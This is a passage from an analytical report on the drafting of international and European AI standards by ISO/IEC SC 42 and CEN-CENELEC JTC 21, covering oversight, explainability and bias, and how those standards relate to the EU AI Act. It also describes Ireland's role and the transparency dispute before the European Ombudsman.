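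Part 3, on statistical methods, has moved slowly. Filip reported in October 2024 that the project had cancelled two meetings for lack of contributions, and asked for "more robust expert engagement". SC 42 lengthened the project's schedule to 36 months. The draft standard (ISO/IEC, 2025) is dated 8 December 2025, and by June 2026 ISO/IEC listed voting on it as closed.

### Control and oversight

Controllability is the property of an AI system that allows a human or another external agent to intervene in its functioning. For such interventions, TS 8200 covers whether a person can observe the system's state, how control passes between person and system, what resources the transfer takes, and how to handle uncertainty during the transfer.

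For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h might signal its driver to take over. If she needs five seconds to put down her phone and understand the situation, the car covers 139 metres before anyone is properly in control. Engineers therefore have to plan for those five seconds, perhaps by making the car slow down until she takes over.

A system can be controllable even when nobody is watching it, so ISO/IEC 42105 extends TS 8200 to human oversight, which ISO/IEC (2025) describes as the human control and monitoring of AI systems. Filip called this a bottom-up approach because it starts with the technical terms of TS 8200 and adds the human role. A companion project was to work from the top down, treating oversight as a matter for managers and boards, but it was among the proposals that still needed more work at the end of the Versailles plenary.

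WG 3 devoted six of its 41 teleconferences before the Versailles meeting to oversight, but the oversight standard, 42105, still fell behind schedule. Filip had planned to have the draft ready by February 2025 and the final standard published in March 2026. The ballot on the draft did not open until 24 November 2025, and Germany was still taking public comments in February 2026, so publication in March was unrealistic.

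The text will be a full international standard, but its content is guidance. It can recommend that a hospital give radiologists enough time to check the tool's results, but an auditor could not treat that as a requirement. This fits poorly with Filip's own call for verifiable requirements that regulators could use.

### Explanation

A person who oversees a system also needs some idea of why it reached a result. SC 42's terminology standard defines explainability as an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. According to a note in the standard, the explanation should answer "Why?" but need not show that the system's course of action was the best one.

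Jaeho Lee's specification, TS 6254, starts with what different stakeholders want from an explanation, then gives guidance on which methods suit those objectives at each stage of a system's life. At the hospital, an engineer looking for faults would want to know which features the tumour detector relies on in general. A radiologist would want to know what made it flag one particular scan, and a heat map could show her. The map would meet the definition only if it highlighted what actually influenced the result, however plausible it looked.

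In *Watching the Shift*, Potter (2025) connects explanation to archives, his own field. He argues that if someone can explain an AI decision, others can document, trace and preserve it. This seems right, though a well-kept record can still contain a bad explanation.

TS 6254 took almost five years to complete. SC 42 agreed to ballot the project in October 2020, and WG 3 later aimed to publish by the end of 2023. A nine-month extension moved the final deadline to 10 November 2024, and the group missed that deadline by ten months.

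According to Filip, the experts had settled their comments with "strong consensus", but making the agreed changes was complex, and editorial problems held up the final ballot. This suggests that disagreement wasn't the main problem by then. The project held no teleconferences between the April and October 2024 plenaries.

### Overlaps and gaps

Filip also complained that projects and working groups coordinated poorly on concepts such as explainability, interpretability, transparency and automation. WG 3 was writing about human oversight while WG 4, the group on use cases and applications, was writing about human-machine teaming, and the two subjects are hard to separate.

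The matrix from 2022 shows how easily this could happen. It lists three definitions of autonomy. One requires a system to follow its own rules as a result of self-learning, while another requires only that it work for long periods without human intervention. A factory robot that repeats a fixed routine all night is autonomous under the second definition but not the first. Some rows of the matrix, including human dignity and traceability, have no entries. At Versailles, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 asked WG 1 to recommend ways of coordinating terms and told the committee manager to consider training editors in terminology.

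Two of the gaps Filip listed were safety in general and the robustness of AI other than neural networks. WG 3 had already published TR 5469 on functional safety, edited by Takashi Egawa and Riccardo Mariani. Functional safety covers the parts of a machine that must work correctly to keep people safe, such as an emergency brake, so it does little to address a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. The group also had a proposal to apply its robustness methods to other algorithms, but at Versailles that too needed more work.

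Generative AI was a newer gap. SC 42's members voted for a project on the risks of generative AI, and national bodies then began a formal ballot on 30 October 2024. The project started in February 2025 under the number TS 25568, and its committee draft is dated 8 May 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). It was thus still at an early stage almost three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT. The planned text covers where the risks come from, which stakeholders face them, and how to analyse and treat them.

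### Is consensus too slow for AI?

These dates partly support the objection that consensus drafting can't keep up with AI, though SC 42 does have faster document types, the technical report and the single-round technical specification. A full standard needs approval from 75% of voting members, first on a draft and then on a final draft (ISO, 2025).

In practice the specifications have not been much faster than full standards. TS 8200 and TS 12791 each took about three years and TS 6254 almost five, while 24029-2, a full standard, took less than four. TS 12791 also went through two ballots instead of one, because of a joint procedure with Europe.

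Building on existing standards is a better answer. WG 3 based its risk guidance on ISO 31000, and its quality model for AI, ISO/IEC 25059, extends SQuaRE, an established family of standards for software quality. This let the experts concentrate on what AI changes. But a standard built this way has to be revised when the standards it builds on change. ISO/IEC 25059 came out in 2023, and by March 2024 SC 42 had approved work on a second edition, partly to update its references to other SQuaRE standards. At Versailles, SC 42 extended that project's schedule from 24 months to 36.

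The delay was probably due more to a shortage of working time than to the voting rules. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 had 61 active projects in September 2025, 17 of them added in the previous year, and it listed "call fatigue" as one of the problems caused by its growth. Simpler voting rules would not have helped a robustness project that lacked contributors.

Another objection is that process standards don't measure what an AI system does. This applies to the guidance on risk management and oversight, but much less to the robustness series, whose methods examine the trained network itself. Two newer WG 3 projects are also closer to measurement. They are a technical report on benchmarking the quality of AI systems and the specification on assessing reliability, which went ahead despite the objections at Versailles. BSI's *ART/1* listed both as in progress in June 2026.

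A method of measurement needs a threshold, but neither the bias survey nor the formal-methods standard sets a general one. The maker of the small scoring system above could choose a range of 0.1 and publish a correct proof of robustness without mentioning that the decision can change at 0.17.

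## How ISO texts feed the EU AI Act, and Ireland's part in it, 2019 to 2026

The EU's AI Act gives some technical standards a legal effect that none of WG 3's documents has on its own. The Act sets out, in general terms, requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of medical devices. A company that follows certain European standards can presume that it has met these requirements. A European committee, rather than ISO or IEC, writes those standards, sometimes using texts from SC 42. Filip heads Ireland's delegations to both that committee and SC 42.

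### From the Commission's request to a presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU legislators have written "essential requirements" and left standards bodies to supply the technical detail. The European Commission starts by sending a request to one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards organisations. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

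The Commission issued its first request, M/593, in May 2023, before the Act was final. It amended the request in June 2025, as M/613, to match the adopted law. The amended request covers data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

JTC 21 then drafts the standards. Commission officials attend its meetings to explain the law and comment on drafts, but they can't vote or write the text. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national body, and then normally to a formal vote.

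Next, European Commission officials assess the standard against the Act and the request. The Commission described its criteria in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of a product, not the competence or resources of the company behind it. WG 3's formal-methods standard would be hard to reconcile with the first criterion, because it lets a maker choose the range of inputs that its proof of robustness covers.

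If the assessment is positive, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard gives a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers, but only after this citation. The standard remains voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to show compliance another way. Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation. If JTC 21's standards are inadequate, the Commission can also write "common specifications", though in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

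### How an ISO text becomes European

JTC 21 can adopt an ISO/IEC document unchanged, adopt it with changes, or write its own. An unchanged document gets a European number. Changes can be small. When CEN and CENELEC adapted ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices, they left the main text unchanged and added annexes relating it to EU law.

Two agreements help the international and European bodies avoid duplicating work. The Vienna Agreement of 1991 links ISO with CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 links IEC with CENELEC. One side can lead a joint project while both vote on the draft in parallel. If the vote succeeds, the same text becomes both an international and a European standard. A presumption of conformity still depends on the Commission requesting the standard and citing it.

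Filip's October 2024 report called for verifiable requirements, meaning standards "suitable to be harmonized with regulations", and linked the need to the relationship with JTC 21 under these two agreements. He also wanted the group to keep comparing its programme with the AI Act, the US NIST risk management framework and Singapore's framework, and to start new projects to fill the gaps. This is his clearest statement about regulation, but it takes up only a few lines on a slide. He didn't say how far an international standard should be adapted to one region's law, and a text that fits the AI Act closely may be less useful in countries that regulate AI differently.

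By mid-2026, SC 42 and JTC 21 had separate texts on many of the same subjects. The table draws mainly on Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet current as of July. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject | ISO/IEC text | European text |
|---|---|---|
| Management system | 42001, published 2023 | EN 18286, published 2026 |
| Risk management | 23894, published 2023 | prEN 18228, draft |
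| Transparency | 12792, published 2025 | prEN 18229-2, draft |
| Human oversight | 42105, draft | prEN 18229-3, draft |
| Unwanted bias | TS 12791, published 2024 | prEN 18283, draft |
| Logging | 24970, draft | prEN 18229-1, draft |

ISO and IEC were often first, but companies will probably get their presumption of conformity from the European texts.

### Three projects shared with JTC 21

ISO/IEC 12792, edited by Rania Wazir, is a transparency taxonomy that sorts the kinds of information people may need about an AI system, such as what data it learned from. ISO and CEN balloted the draft in parallel, and the experts had to leave ISO's online drafting platform because it didn't support such ballots. Administrative problems at an earlier stage had already delayed the work by about two months. The experts were still working through comments on the draft at Versailles in October 2024, and the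 standard was published in 2025.

A shared taxonomy could help a hospital and a supplier avoid the kind of misunderstanding that XLIFF 2.0 was meant to prevent. But it names information without obliging the supplier to disclose it, which may be why JTC 21 is also writing its own transparency standard.

WG 3 extended the schedule of the bias specification, TS 12791, to 36 months so that JTC 21's European members could take part in the second ballot. The specification still came out four months before its final deadline. Even with the joint ballot, it could not have the legal effect of a harmonised standard, because EU law reserves that status for full European standards, not technical specifications.

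The project on AI-enhanced nudging, ISO/IEC 25029, instead began in JTC 21. ISO then took the lead in a joint project, which SC 42's members approved in April 2024. Nudging means steering people's choices without forbidding any of them, as when a shopping app preselects the most expensive delivery option.

According to Filip's slides, the draft had to be transferred manually from CEN's platform to ISO's, and JTC 21 had supplied the wrong information about the editor. He described the national bodies' comments as "challenging", and the first international meetings agreed on major changes to the text. Filip wondered whether the group could extend its 18-month schedule, since JTC 21 had already developed the project. The Versailles plenary extended it to 36 months, and the standard was still a draft in July 2026.

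WG 3 cut audits from the project's scope to stay neutral on conformity assessment. This neutrality is practical in Europe because the AI Act has its own rules on when a company may assess its own system and when it needs an outside body, and a standard that prescribed either could contradict them. The group also changed who the scope says should be protected, from "civil society or individuals" to individuals, groups and society as a whole.

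### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The Commission ruled out ISO/IEC 42001, an existing SC 42 standard that had looked suitable, for this purpose because it found "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act treat risk and in what their management systems are for.

ISO 31000, on which WG 3 based its own risk guidance, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which the organisation chooses. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Act's purpose is to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

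Suppose the company that makes the tumour detector could spend €2 million to fix its poor performance for the patient's group, and expects the missed cancers to cost it €300,000 in claims and lost sales. If its objectives are mainly financial, it can record the risk, tolerate it and still have followed a sound risk procedure. Under the Act, the relevant harm is the 30 cancers in every 100 that the tool misses in her group. The company has to reduce that risk as far as technically feasible, even if the repair would cost it more than the missed cancers.

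The example is slightly unfair, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their systems affect individuals and society. But organisations have more freedom under the standard to decide how much weight to give those effects.

The Commission's ruling concerned only one standard and one article, so it wasn't a general rejection of ISO's work. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of JTC 21's own drafts and also found fault with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

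### Late standards and a postponed law

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, April 2025. The Commission then gave them until August 2026, the month the high-risk rules were due to apply. In a presentation circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), JTC 21 explained that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, and that many of the committee's experts had never drafted a standard.

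In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see these drafts for information and final comments. If the public enquiry on a standard was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

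Skipping the vote saves time, but it weakens the enquiry. If a consumer group points out that a draft lacks a test for some kind of bias, and enough national bodies approve the draft anyway, companies could rely on the standard for years before the next version adds the test. CEN-CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary and stressed that the enquiry remained open to everyone.

In May 2026 the Council and Parliament also gave companies more time by adopting the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were missing. The European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists the current dates. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, which would probably include the tumour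 detector, apply from 2 August 2028.

On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited the first harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. JTC 21 wrote this standard for Article 17, where ISO/IEC 42001 had failed. The other harmonised standards were still in development that month, according to the European Parliament, so no text from WG 3 had yet gained legal effect under the Act.

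The Commission had also not requested standards for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. It points their makers to a code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

### Ireland's part

Ireland has had an unusually visible role in this work for a small country. NSAI provides the secretariat for WG 3, and it hosted SC 42's plenary in Dublin in April 2019, six months after the working group began. NSAI (2020) reported "intense debate" about trustworthiness at the three-day meeting. Ireland also chose to adopt SC 42's publications directly as Irish standards rather than wait for European versions (NSAI, 2021).

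Filip chairs NSAI's committee on AI and, according to his CPDP biography, leads the Irish delegations to SC 42 and JTC 21. He therefore speaks for Ireland in SC 42, where he is also a convenor and supposed to be neutral between countries. NSAI has also given him its 1997 Award (the year is part of the name).

JTC 21 met in Dublin on 12–14 February 2024, its first plenary after EU negotiators reached provisional agreement on the AI Act. More than 80 experts attended, and European Parliament committees voted on the Act during the same days. The sessions took place in the offices of Microsoft Ireland, which NSAI's *Ireland hosts plenary sessions on standards development in AI* names as co-host. Dave Lewis, by then interim director of the ADAPT Centre, took part in an accompanying panel discussion with the centre.

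In 2020, as part of the government's plans for AI, NSAI set up a "Top Team" at the enterprise ministry's request, with experts from business, universities, civil society and the public sector. The team had separate working groups for small companies, multinationals, researchers, and legal and social questions. In NSAI's *Paper outlining the deliberations of the Top Team on Standards in AI* (2023), the team called for free guidance and practical tools to help smaller businesses comply with the Act.

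NSAI's *AI Standards & Assurance Roadmap* (2023), published at the same time in July, aimed to increase Irish experts' participation and influence in international AI standards. It also said NSAI was preparing to apply to become a notified body, an organisation authorised to assess whether high-risk systems comply with the Act. If it became one, NSAI would both help write standards and charge companies for assessments that use them. It already combines standardisation and certification in other fields, but the combination is a good reason to have separate staff for the two jobs.

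### Who writes the rules?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committees' minutes, require consultants to name their clients, and secure a better balance of interests.

The group relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to such standards. The group argued that the drafting of these standards should therefore be as open as lawmaking is expected to be. The Ombudsman's office also saw the drafting as more than technical work. In announcing its inquiry, it described "broader discretionary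 choices" about protecting fundamental rights, according to the text reproduced in IOI's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*.

The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, so the judgments do not cover drafts or minutes. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The Commission also opposed applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, saying they would exclude companies that make AI systems, whose expertise the committee needs.

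CEN and CENELEC defended their openness in an annex to the reply. They pointed to the public enquiry, JTC 21's website and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers, and said they had done more than usual to inform the public. Their rules still restrict working documents to participating organisations.

The evidence about who takes part in JTC 21 is mixed. The Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. But the results are on a platform closed to the public, and a headcount can't show who has the time to write most of the text. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, runs the working group on risk and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. Both receive EU money for their work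 on standards, though the Commission accepts that such organisations still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

The Commission has a reasonable argument for keeping unfinished drafts out of the law, but a weaker one for leaving affiliations undisclosed. Knowing who wrote a standard is most useful while others can still change it, and they may not be able to once it has been cited.

The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Two days later, the office announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had nevertheless asked the Commission to improve transparency.

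Filip's own position illustrates the dispute. He works for Huawei, which has a commercial interest in AI rules. This is a potential conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that he has steered any text in Huawei's favour. His CPDP biography lists the job alongside his Irish and international posts, so readers can take it into account. But the Commission says JTC 21's online platform identifies experts only by the national body that appointed them, which in his case would be Ireland's.
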